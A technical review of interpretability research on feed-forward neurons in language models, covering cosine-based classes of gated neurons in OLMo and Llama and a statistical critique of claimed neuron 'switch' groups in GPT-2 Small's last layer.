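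Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5. They sort neurons into six classes by the up–down cosine and the absolute value of the gate–down cosine. The examples below are from OLMo-7B, and the two numbers after each are its cosines.

| Class | cos(up, down) | Size of cos(gate, down) | Share of OLMo-7B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% | 28.4737, "review" (0.71, 0.50) |
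| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% | 28.9766, "well" (0.60, 0.41) |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% | 31.9634, "again" (−0.85, 0.72) |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% | 29.10900, "these" (−0.58, 0.50) |
| Proportional change | between | above 0.5 | 6.8% | 30.10972, "when" (−0.42, 0.58) |
| Orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | 54.6% | 29.4180, "there" (0.07, 0.41) |

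In a conditional neuron, the gate responds to a different feature from the one the neuron changes. For example, the up and down weights might both represent the prediction "review" while the gate detects whether a verb is likely to come next. The neuron would then strengthen "review" only when a verb is likely.

The words in the table come from comparing each weight vector with the vectors that the model's last matrix uses to score tokens. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores suggest what the neuron reads or writes. Gerstner and Schütze then checked the texts in a 20-million-token sample that activated each neuron most strongly.

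The enrichment neuron is the simplest. All three of its weight vectors point towards "review", and it activated most strongly on the line break between an e-book's description and the word "Reviews". The conditional enrichment neuron does much the same for "well", and it activated most strongly on "Oh", just before ", well".

Neuron 29.10900 shows why the word "depletion" can mislead. Its down weight points towards "these" and its up weight points away from it. Its gate weight favours "today" and "nowadays" over "these". When the stream contains a prediction such as "nowadays" but not "these", the gate and up readings are both positive and the neuron adds "these", which makes sense because "these days" means much the same as "nowadays". It counts as depletion because the cosine between its up and down weights is negative, so the neuron weakens the "not these" direction that it reads.

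The proportional change neuron promotes "when" through negative activations. Its gate opens if "when" is absent, and the size of its output then depends on how strongly words such as "timing" and "dates" are present. If they are absent too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Its most negative activation was on "at" in a garbled sentence that continued with "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a machine had paraphrased "at once", and that the model had seen other paraphrases with "at when". Many of the neuron's other large negative activations were on "at" where the correct phrase was "at once", so the neuron may partly reflect a quirk of the training data.

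The orthogonal output neuron reads words such as "here" and "therein" and writes "there". Its largest activation was on "or" in "here or there". The input and output are clearly related in meaning even though the cosines are small, so a small cosine doesn't show that a neuron's input and output are unrelated.

### The pattern across layers

Gerstner and Schütze applied the classification to their twelve gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they read, meaning they belong to a class other than orthogonal output. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons write to a direction they read, and three-quarters of those are conditional enrichment neurons.

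In all twelve models, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers and the last layers tend towards depletion. The median up–down cosine is positive in early layers and slightly negative by the end. This doesn't mean that most late neurons are depletion neurons, since the cutoff is −0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, a separate cluster near depletion appears only in the last three layers. Some other models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in their later-middle layers.

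These neurons may plausibly add associated facts, which would explain the early pattern. Neuron 4.10859 of OLMo-7B, a conditional enrichment neuron, activates on "Thailand". When Gerstner and Schütze compared its weights with the model's input vectors for tokens, "Thailand" was among the top matches for both the gate and the down weight, and the down weight also matched "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Another neuron in the same layer activates on "Massachusetts", and "Boston" is among the matches for its reading weights. Earlier work on factual recall had found that models add such related information to the stream before they retrieve a specific fact. Late depletion neurons might instead remove information that no longer helps predict the next token. Both explanations were hypotheses in 2025, and Gerstner and Schütze called the analysis behind the early-layer examples quick and dirty.

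The pattern also differs from what researchers found in ungated models. In GPT-2, neurons that write against what they read are mostly in the earlier layers. In OPT, which uses ReLU, some early neurons detect a token and then suppress it. Results from older models may therefore not hold for gated ones.

The label "orthogonal output" is too strong for many neurons given it. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as OLMo-7B, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A neuron with an up–down cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above that mean, but still counts as orthogonal if its gate–down cosine is also below the cutoff. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero. Many "orthogonal" neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below it, which suggests they also strengthen or weaken their input to some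 extent.

Up–down cosines of nearly 1 are rare, so a neuron seldom writes exactly what it reads. This fits better with neurons adding related information than with neurons merely amplifying what is already there.

### Double checking

In most neurons the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, yet in several of the examples both seem to detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It is possible because two perpendicular weights can each partly align with the concept's direction. In two dimensions, for example, if the gate weight is (1, 0), the up weight is (0, 1), and the concept's direction is (1, 1), the weights have a cosine of 0 with each other but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept.

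Perpendicular weights make the neuron more selective. If both weights were (1, 0), the neuron would have a sizeable positive activation for any input with a large positive first coordinate, which covers half of the plane. With perpendicular weights, a sizeable positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which leaves only a quarter of the plane. The activation is also weakly positive when both coordinates are negative.

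| Input | Activation, both weights (1, 0) | Activation, gate (1, 0) and up (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, 0) | 3.52 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 3.52 | −3.52 |

In the last row, the gate is open but the two checks disagree, so the neuron subtracts its down weight. For the neuron to act as a detector that only adds its output, something else would have to prevent this case. Otherwise, the model would have to use the subtraction.

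Gerstner and Schütze suggest that so many neurons have perpendicular gate and up weights because double checking is useful. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the weights could have stayed that way from the start of training. Evidence for double checking has to show that both weights are similar to the same concept. Neuron 29.4180 is a good example because its gate and up weights have a cosine of only −0.03 and "here" is a top token for both. The "well" and "these" neurons are weaker examples because their gate–up cosines are about 0.5, so the two checks overlap considerably.

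The classes can also hide this structure. If the gate and up weights are perpendicular and the down weight lies halfway between them, the down weight has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the neuron counts as enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze call such cases atypical. In OLMo-7B, 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons are atypical, so most are unlike the "review" neuron, whose weights all lie along roughly one direction.

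### One reading direction for each sign

A neuron that reads two directions is awkward to compare with other units, most of which read only one. Shabalin and Piotrowski get around this by splitting each neuron into two, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, and giving each half its own direction. (They also use the halves as a sparse replacement for the block.)

When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to $g\cdot u$, and a product can always be written as a difference of squares:

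$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big]$$

Each term on the right depends on the input along a single direction, since $g+u = (w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}})\cdot x$ and $g-u = (w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}})\cdot x$. For a large positive activation, $g+u$ must be large in magnitude and $g-u$ comparatively small. A large negative activation requires the reverse. With $g=5$ and $u=5$ the formula gives (100 − 0)/4 = 25, and with $g=5$ and $u=-5$ it gives (0 − 100)/4 = −25.

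The effective reading directions are therefore up plus gate for positive activations and up minus gate for negative ones. When the gate is open and $u$ is negative, the input's projection onto up minus gate is negative, so the input points along gate minus up.

Many pairs of readings have the same product, such as 3 and 3 or 6 and 1.5, so the identity alone doesn't explain why one direction should be enough. But if the two readings are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the pair (3, 3) is about 25,000 times as likely as (6, 1.5). Under that assumption, strong activations come mostly from inputs where the two readings are about equal in size, and those inputs lie along the sum or the difference of the weights.

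The approximation gets worse as the gate closes. $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is 95% of $g$ at $g=3$ but only 73% at $g=1$. The formula fails for negative $g$. At $g=u=-5$, for example, it gives an activation of 25, while the true value is 0.17. Negating the input changes the sign of both readings, so their product stays the same, but a real neuron's response changes greatly.

Unequal weight lengths cause another problem. If the gate and up weights are perpendicular and equally long, tripling the gate weight and dividing the up weight by three leaves the product $g\cdot u$ unchanged but reduces the angle between their sum and the gate weight from 45° to about 6°. Dividing each weight by its length before adding them avoids this. The dot product of the sum and the difference is $\lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{gate}}\rVert^2$, which depends only on the weights' lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski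 instead say that these two effective directions are nearly perpendicular because the gate and up weights are.

The gradient formula of Oh and colleagues shows that even when the gate is open, the direction that matters for a moderate activation varies with the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are consistent with this. They used an automated test to measure how easily a unit's activating examples can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features for the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

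### Sorting activations by sign

A neuron's weights show which inputs it could respond to, but not which inputs occur in real text. For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations of $g$ and $u$ occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the averages of $g$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, $u$ and $a$, and the 16 texts where each quantity was most extreme. No text appears twice in the same list, so one repetitive document can't fill it.

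Neuron 31.9634, the depletion neuron in the table, shows why the four combinations are worth separating. In GLUScope, its down weight points towards "again" and both of its reading weights point away from "again". (The 2025 paper uses the opposite signs for the up and down weights, so its positive activations are GLUScope's negative ones.) The gate and up weights have a cosine of 0.72, so $g$ and $u$ should usually have the same sign. They would agree in 75% of cases if inputs were spread evenly in every direction.

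$g$ was positive and $u$ negative at 67.7% of positions. Both were negative at 17.3%, and $u$ was positive, with $g$ of either sign, at the remaining 15%. The signs therefore agreed in at most a third of cases, less than half the rate expected from the weights.

The likely reason is that inputs to a block are spread unevenly across directions. The up reading was negative at 85% of positions, so the stream probably has a fairly constant component that lowers $u$ without also lowering $g$. A cosine weights all directions equally, including those in which real inputs have almost no component.

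The combinations also have different effects. When $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative, the neuron subtracts "again". Its strongest such activation, −5.12, came just before "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron lowers the score of "again" where a similar adverb is the right continuation. When both are positive, the neuron adds "again" in seemingly unrelated texts, most strongly (3.48) on "door" before "often". They suspect that the stream sometimes points away from "again" by accident, because it has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and that the neuron corrects for this. Only the examples support these two explanations.

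In the "once again" cases both readings are negative. The reading weights point away from "again", so negative readings mean that "again" is already present in the stream. The product of the small negative $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ and the negative $u$ is positive, so the neuron adds a little more "again". Here a depletion neuron strengthens what it reads, as the bracket in the first formula implies when $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ and the up–down dot product are both negative.

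These activations never exceeded 1.58. Because SiLU cannot go below −0.28, reaching 1.58 required a $u$ of −5.7 or lower, so the gate's output was close to zero while $u$ was large in magnitude.

### When a closed gate reverses the reading

The same reversal occurs in conditional enrichment neurons, which are far more common. If such a neuron has an up–down cosine of 0.6, it strengthens its input when the gate is open and slightly weakens it when the gate is a little below zero. Its average effect depends on how often each happens.

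Oh and colleagues measure this average by averaging the effective reader, the gradient of a neuron's activation, over many inputs and taking its dot product with the down weight. The result is negative if the neuron tends to write against what it responds to. For a gated neuron whose gate and down weights are perpendicular, the result equals the average of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ times the up–down dot product. Suppose $g$ is 2 at some positions and −1 at all the others, so $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is 1.76 or −0.27. The average of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is then negative unless the gate is open at more than 13% of positions. A neuron that strengthens its input a lot at one position in ten would therefore be classified as opposing it.

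Two studies of OLMo-1B found nearly opposite patterns. Gerstner and Schütze found that the median up–down cosine is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Oh and colleagues selected the 16 neurons with the strongest average coupling in each block and found that they write against what they respond to in every block except the last, where they reinforce it. The studies cover different sets of neurons, so the results need not conflict, but closed gates could also account for part of the difference. Oh and colleagues point out that the two kinds of reading can disagree when a gate rests closed. GLUScope's data for OLMo-7B are consistent with this, since neurons with higher up–down cosines had open gates less often.

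An intervention provides better evidence that models use the negative part of the activation function. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small class of neurons that give very different values for similar inputs. Removing these neurons causes the model to collapse. The differences show up among negative pre-activations (negative inputs to the activation function), especially in early layers, and often involve tokens that matter for syntax. Setting only the negative pre-activations of a few such neurons to zero disrupted the model's grammar, while control interventions did not. SiLU's negative values therefore can't be treated as noise in general, though this result doesn't show that the "again" neuron matters.

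### How single-neuron labels go wrong

The six examples from OLMo-7B are much easier to interpret than a typical neuron. Gerstner and Schütze looked only at the 0.5% of the model's neurons whose down weight strongly promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens. Within each class, they then generally took the neuron with the most extreme token scores. They chose the "well" neuron from a pool of 48, out of more than 120,000 conditional enrichment neurons. All six examples are in the last four of the model's 32 layers, whereas conditional enrichment neurons are most common in much earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that critics could call this cherry-picking and that their interpretations may not carry over to earlier or polysemantic neurons.

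The classes also depend heavily on the cutoff of 0.5. The "these" neuron has a gate–down cosine of magnitude 0.4992, so a difference of 0.001 would move it from conditional depletion to depletion. Four of the six examples would change class with a cutoff of 0.4, and four would with a cutoff of 0.6. The medians and full distributions of the cosines don't depend on the cutoff, and they support the same broad trend across layers. For a single neuron, it is better to report the three cosines than its class.

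Labels based on the strongest activating texts can fail in a different way, because they describe a neuron's inputs and not its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs because the two contexts have little in common, but its output is the same in both. Interpreting that output correctly also requires knowing the sign of the activation. This neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it writes the opposite of its down weight.

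Top examples are still a reasonable place to start, because strong activations seem to matter most. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. They also found that most neurons have only one kind of computational role, or one that is far more important than the rest. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) cites an essay by Nick Cammarata, a colleague of Tigges and Kowal, that puts the share of neuron signs with one main job at about 90%. inneratom-ai also notes that the sparsity figures in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* all come from a single model. Even if the pattern is general, weak activations can have a clear meaning too, as in the "once again" cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong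 activations, but say their informal checks suggest that weak ones can be just as interpretable or more so.

Token lists drawn from the weights have their own weakness, since one vector can combine several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into channels that each correspond to a set of tokens, then tests the split by removing one channel at a time. Removing a channel from the down weight made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in what the neuron promoted, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent. The channels can therefore be separated in practice. But the test only covers what a neuron promotes, and a neuron can clearly promote a word without affecting the model's predictions much.

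The six classes had no comparable test in 2025. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation to future work, including tests of whether conditional enrichment neurons really enrich concepts and depletion neurons remove unneeded information. A follow-up by Gerstner and colleagues, *Weakening neurons* (2026), sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones. According to Oh and colleagues, it compares the cosines with those of mismatched pairs of weights. This gives a chance level, which the fixed cutoff lacked. The longer title of an earlier draft attributes "outsize influence" to weakening neurons, but a large influence wouldn't by itself establish what the neurons are for.

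In ungated models that they had trained themselves, Oh and colleagues flipped the sign of the down weights of neurons that write against what they read. The models' output shifted towards common tokens, which shows that the direction of the write matters in those models. A gated neuron needs a more specific test, because the same flip would reverse its write at every position, including those where a nearly closed gate had already reversed its usual effect.

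## Finding groups of neurons that act as a switch

Weights and top examples describe neurons one at a time, but a block might also switch between two modes through the coordinated firing of many neurons. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, the paper that fitted polynomials to the nonlinear residual, Balogh looked for such coordination in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the last of its twelve layers. That layer's block has 3,072 ungated GELU neurons, so any gate in it is implicit.

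Neurons in the same block can't turn each other on or off, so a switch inside one block can only be a pattern in which some neurons tend to fire when others are silent. The cause of this pattern is already in the residual stream that the block receives as input.

### From firing rates to a group

Balogh fitted a linear surrogate to the block and sorted tokens of Wikipedia text by the size of the nonlinear residual. Balogh then compared how often each neuron fires on tokens with large and small residuals, and selected the neurons whose firing rates differ most. This requires binarising the activations, so any activation above a cutoff, nominally 0.1, counts as firing. Finally, Balogh counted how often the selected neurons fire on the same tokens.

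Neuron N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens. Seven others (N2, N2361, N2460, N2928, N1831, N1245 and N2600) usually fire, but tend not to on the tokens where N2123 does. Balogh calls N2123 an exception handler and the seven a consensus. The table groups about 500,000 tokens by how many of the seven fire. The norm is the length of the whole block's output vector.

| How many of the seven fire | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Average output norm |
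|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

As more of the seven fire, N2123 goes from firing almost always to almost never, and the output norm falls by nearly two-thirds. These counts imply that an average of 2.1 of the seven fire when N2123 does, and 5.6 when it doesn't. Balogh interprets the seven as a quorum, with the block having little to do when they agree and performing the nonlinear processing that the token needs when they don't.

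### How much exclusivity chance produces

Balogh also reports that N2123 and the seven neurons are 93% to 98% mutually exclusive. The exclusivity of two neurons is the share of tokens where only one fires, out of all tokens where at least one does. It equals 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the share of those tokens where both fire.

The trouble is that a neuron that rarely fires has little opportunity to overlap with anything. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, worked out the overlap to expect by chance, for ecologists who want to know whether two species avoid each other or are merely uncommon. If two independent neurons fire at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected overlap is

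$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}$$

N2123 is on 11.3% of the time, and a usually-on neuron 78.3%. If the two were unrelated, both would be on 8.8% of the time and at least one 80.8%, giving an expected overlap of 0.088/0.808, or 0.11. They would therefore be about 89% "exclusive" by chance, compared with the observed 95.7%.

The effect is real, but exclusivity is a bad way to express it. At 95.7% exclusivity, both neurons fire on 3.7% of all tokens, compared with the 8.8% expected by chance. The usually-on neuron fires on 78% of tokens overall and on 33% of the tokens where N2123 fires. That is a large drop, but it isn't what most readers would take "96% mutually exclusive" to mean.

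The formula also gives a minimum for the exclusivity expected by chance in other cases. If two neurons fire independently, their overlap can't exceed the firing rate of the rarer one, so exclusivity is at least 1 minus that rate. In layer 7, Balogh reports 99% exclusivity for a neuron that fires on 8% of tokens, compared with at least 92% by chance. In layer 0, the reported exclusivity is 94%, compared with at least 91% by chance.

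Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the expected overlap from the observed overlap, which here gives 0.04 − 0.11 = −0.07. They also provide a significance test, but it is nearly useless with half a million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be about 0.0003, so even a trivial departure from chance would be statistically significant.

### Random groups and an untrained network

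Balogh compared the real group with 1,000 random groups of neurons, and 220 of the random groups had higher exclusivity. Exclusivity therefore doesn't distinguish this group from an arbitrary one, which agrees with the base-rate calculation. None of the random groups matched the real group's firing gradient, so the gradient does distinguish it.

The table contains another sign of coordination. The seven neurons fire on 74.5% of tokens on average. If they fired independently, all seven would be silent together on at most 0.007% of tokens (0.255 to the seventh power). They are silent together on 2.3%, more than 300 times as often, so their activity is correlated. This doesn't require a vote, because a single signal in the residual stream that all seven read would have the same effect.

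The gradient was also absent from an untrained network with the same architecture. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a follow-up on the same layer, reports that in such a network N2123's firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points depending on how many consensus neurons fired, compared with about 94 points in the trained model.

Running the full analysis on a randomised network is a worthwhile control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends it and lists several interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks, but calls passing such a test a low bar. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs in a dead salmon.

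In this case the test was probably even easier to pass. The untrained network's "exception neuron" fired on about 64% of tokens, which suggests that Balogh kept the neuron numbers from the trained model. Before training, those numbers refer to arbitrary neurons. The random groups have the same weakness because nobody had searched for them, whereas the real group was found by searching through 3,072 neurons. A fairer control would repeat the search in the untrained network and compare the best group found there with the real one.

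*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as reinitialising a single block, which would suit this case well. If one randomised only layer 11's feed-forward block and left the rest of the model trained, the block's new neurons would receive a realistic residual stream. If a search still found a rare neuron opposed by several common ones, that would show that the pattern comes mostly from the stream and that the block didn't have to learn it.

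### Choosing neurons by what they are meant to predict

Balogh selected the neurons because their firing rates change with the nonlinear residual, then presented their firing as a predictor of how much nonlinear computation the block does. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means dividing the data by a criterion already tied to the outcome. One of its examples is a study that groups neurons by their baseline activity and then tests how that activity changes.

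Double dipping makes this result less surprising. If N2123 fires more when the residual is large and the other seven neurons fire less, then N2123 will tend to fire when the seven are silent, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The direction of the gradient therefore follows almost automatically from the selection, though its steepness is still informative. The usual concern with double dipping, that the search picks up noise, is minor here because the sample has 500,000 tokens.

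Balogh trained a logistic regression on eight neurons to identify the 25% of tokens with the largest residuals. Only one of the eight, N2600, is also in the consensus set. The regression was 79.2% accurate with binarised activations and 78.8% accurate with the original continuous values, and Balogh concludes that binarising loses essentially nothing.

But always answering "not in the top quarter" is right 75% of the time. The eight neurons add only about 4 percentage points to that, so there was little information to lose by making their values binary. The continuous values also contain all the information in the binary ones, so they can do worse only because logistic regression can't itself apply a cutoff to each input. On a harder task, predicting the size of the block's output, the continuous values explained 36% of the variance and the binary ones 22%. A small decision tree on binary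 firing did slightly better at identifying the tokens that need the block, with 80.7% against a baseline of 74.7%.

The same eight neurons also seem to track grammar. Balogh recorded which of the eight were on for each token, then compared tokens that are barely nonlinear with tokens that the surrogate handles well. One pattern, with N2821 on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common among the barely nonlinear tokens. It occurred mainly on function words such as "a", "and" and "is". Another pattern picked out subject pronouns and was 14 times as common. Balogh describes the block as a soft part-of-speech tagger.

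If each of eight independent neurons made the pattern 1.6 times as likely in one class as in the other, these ratios would multiply, making the whole pattern about 43 times as likely. Balogh also chose the eight neurons because their firing rates differ between these classes. A ratio of 41 could therefore come from eight modest differences without any joint logic. Showing that the combination matters would require comparing the pattern's frequency within each class with the frequency predicted from the eight separate firing rates.

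### A longer output need not be a more important one

In the table, the norm rises from 70 to 194 as the consensus disappears. The block may be doing more work, but an earlier paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), suggests another explanation. It covers a class of last-layer neurons with unusually long output weights and almost no direct effect on token scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues call them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the model's predictions are. N2123 is one of the six they examined in GPT-2 Small.

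Entropy neurons work through the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream just before the final matrix scores the tokens. They write almost entirely into a small set of directions, roughly the last dozen of the stream's 768, that this matrix maps to almost zero. When one of them adds a long vector there, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream. The token scores move closer together, so the model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues attribute about 80% of these neurons' effect to the rescaling.

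The overlap with Balogh's results goes beyond N2123. *Darkness Visible* names 20 neurons as parts of the exception handler, and they include at least four of the six entropy neurons: N2123, N2910, N584 and N2378. Twenty neurons chosen at random from 3,072 would include about 0.04 of the six on average. Neither of Balogh's papers cites the earlier work.

If N2123 and N2910 write long vectors in directions that barely affect the final matrix's output, the norm of the block's output can rise steeply on tokens where they fire, even if the block's computation is no more complex. That norm also includes N2123's own output, which adds to the circularity. The norm is a poor measure of the block's importance, which has to be measured with an intervention.

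Balogh reports that N2123's down weight has a cosine of 0.838 with the average down weight of the seven consensus neurons, so the block keeps writing in much the same direction when N2123 takes over from them. This is another problem for the idea of a switch, because switching between two computations should presumably change what the block writes, and here mostly the size of the output seems to change.

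### The 27-neuron program

*Darkness Visible* presents the layer as a readable program with 27 named neurons: the seven in the consensus and the 20 in the exception handler. Shortened and put in plain words, it runs:

```
if N2123 is strongly active (11.3% of tokens):
    5 Core neurons push towards "the", "in", "and", "a"
    10 Differentiators lower the scores of wrong candidates
    5 Specialists respond to paragraph and clause boundaries
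otherwise:
    the block mostly does no good
in either case:
    about 3,040 other neurons adjust the prediction
```

Each of the seven consensus neurons also gets a label. For instance, N2 fires on "and" or "but" in the middle of a clause, and N2600 fires on currencies, dates and names.

The program is easier to read than to test. Balogh splits the block's output into the named groups plus the remainder and shows that the parts add up to the original to within rounding error. Any division of the neurons would pass this check, even one into odd- and even-numbered neurons, because the block's output is a sum over neurons. The "if" in the program describes a correlation, since Balogh says that N2123 only indicates which path is active and does not control it, and removing that neuron alone has almost no effect.

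The order of the steps comes from the analysis, not the model. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the stream already favours "moon" before the block. Adding the Core neurons' output moves the prediction towards "the", the Differentiators then suppress other candidates, and the remaining neurons bring "moon" back. Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern. But all 3,072 neurons write at once, so the model never passes through the state where "the" is ahead. Adding the groups in a different order would give different intermediate predictions but the same sum.

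The base-rate problem also affects the Core. Balogh describes its five neurons as fused because their overlaps range from 0.91 to 0.998, whereas two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time would have an overlap of about 0.90. But these overlaps seem to cover only the tokens where N2123 is strongly active, and the Core neurons fire on 90% to 100% of those tokens. Two independent neurons that each fire 99.9% of the time would have an expected overlap of 0.998. N2123 fires on all of these tokens by definition, so its overlap with any other neuron is that neuron's firing rate. High overlap among neurons that are nearly always on is weak evidence that they work together.

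It also isn't clear that most of the named neurons are closely related to N2123. Balogh divided each neuron's firing rate on tokens where N2123 fires by its overall firing rate. Only six neurons, including N2123 itself, stood out, and most of the others had ratios between 0.96 and 1.01. The comparison uses a loose definition of firing, by which N2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens, so no ratio could exceed 1.41. N584's ratio is 1.33, which means that nearly all of its firing happens when N2123 is on. The other four Core neurons are not among the six, so they appear to fire about as often whether N2123 is on or not, which is odd if they form the core of an exception handler.

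Balogh considers the remaining 3,040 or so unnamed neurons entangled. They make up 99% of the block and, by this account, carry its knowledge of context. Even if every label on the other 27 neurons is right, most of what the layer computes is still unexplained.

### A search that missed the known group

*Darkness Visible* claims that layer 11 is the only layer with this kind of structure, and predicts that deeper models will have it in their last layer. The evidence comes from an automatic search of all twelve layers for an exception neuron and others that fire with it. Such a search needs a positive control, and layer 11 is the obvious one because the right answer there is known. The search failed on that layer, where the largest overlap it found was 0.123, compared with 0.998 for the known group.

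If the method can't find a group in the layer where Balogh had already described one, its failure to find groups elsewhere is weak evidence that they don't exist. The overlaps themselves suggest what went wrong:

| Layers | Exception neuron's firing rate | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 |
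| 11, known group | 11.3% | 0.998 |

In every row except the last, the largest overlap nearly equals the exception neuron's firing rate. Any neuron has this overlap with a partner that is always on, as the formula for independent neurons shows when $p_2$ approaches 1. So the search was probably just finding neurons that fire nearly all the time, in which case its overlaps contain almost no information about coordination in any layer.

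The gap between 0.123 and 0.998 could even come from measuring the same thing in two ways. An always-on neuron has an overlap of about 0.11 with N2123 over all tokens, but an overlap of 1 over only the tokens where N2123 fires. The last row probably uses the second measurement and the other rows the first. If so, comparing them can't show that layer 11 is special.

The earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, instead describes exception neurons with one or more consensus partners in layers 0, 7, 8, 10 and 11, in an arrangement that becomes more elaborate with depth. It found only single "gateway" neurons in layers 1 to 3 and neither kind of structure in layers 4 to 6. The two papers used different search methods, and the later one doesn't account for the groups the earlier one found in other layers. Balogh's attempt to find the group in larger GPT-2 models doesn't resolve the discrepancy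 either.

### One neuron, two firing rates

All of these counts depend on what it means for a neuron to fire, and the two papers disagree on this. For the same neuron, N2123, in the same model, with text from the same source and a nominal cutoff of 0.1, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports firing on 11.3% of tokens and *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9%.

Part of the difference may arise because *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1. GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, and its output is below −0.1 for inputs between roughly −1.5 and −0.25, so a neuron that is mildly switched off counts as firing. If the earlier paper counted only positive activations, about 60% of tokens would have to give N2123 an input in that range for both rates to be correct, which is plausible for a neuron that is usually off.

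The consensus neurons fire more often in the later paper, as this explanation predicts. Their average firing rate rises from 74.5% to 85.1%. The share of tokens where all seven are silent falls from 2.3% to 0.1%, because silence now requires all seven activations to be close to zero.

However, Balogh also writes that most of N2123's activations cluster around 0.3, with a smaller cluster above 1.5. Negative GELU outputs never exceed 0.17 in size, so activations of size 0.3 must be positive, and a cutoff of 0.1 would count them with or without absolute values. The earlier rate should then have been far above 11.3%. The 0.3 may instead refer to the size of the neuron's input before GELU, since an input of −0.3 gives an output of about −0.115, which passes the cutoff only in absolute value. Alternatively, the earlier paper may have used a higher cutoff for N2123 than the nominal one, since the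 later paper gets exactly 11.3% with a cutoff of 1.0. Balogh has released code with *Darkness Visible*, so applying both rules to the same text should resolve the discrepancy.

The definition of firing affects the interpretation as well as the counts. In the earlier paper, the tokens where all seven consensus neurons are silent are mostly function words, and the next token is easy to predict, with a perplexity of 5.4 compared with 39.5 where all seven fire. In *Darkness Visible*, 27% of such tokens are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and the model gives its top candidate for the next token a lower probability before the block acts, averaging 0.057 compared with 0.249 where all seven fire. The label "no consensus" therefore seems to refer to different sets of tokens in the two papers.

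It is hard to determine even how the seven neurons were selected. *Darkness Visible* states that each fires on more than 75% of tokens, but the earlier paper gives an average of 74.5%, so at least one must have fallen below 75% there. Another criterion in *Darkness Visible* compares a neuron's down weight with the block's average output on tokens where consensus is high, but those tokens can't be identified without already knowing which neurons form the consensus.

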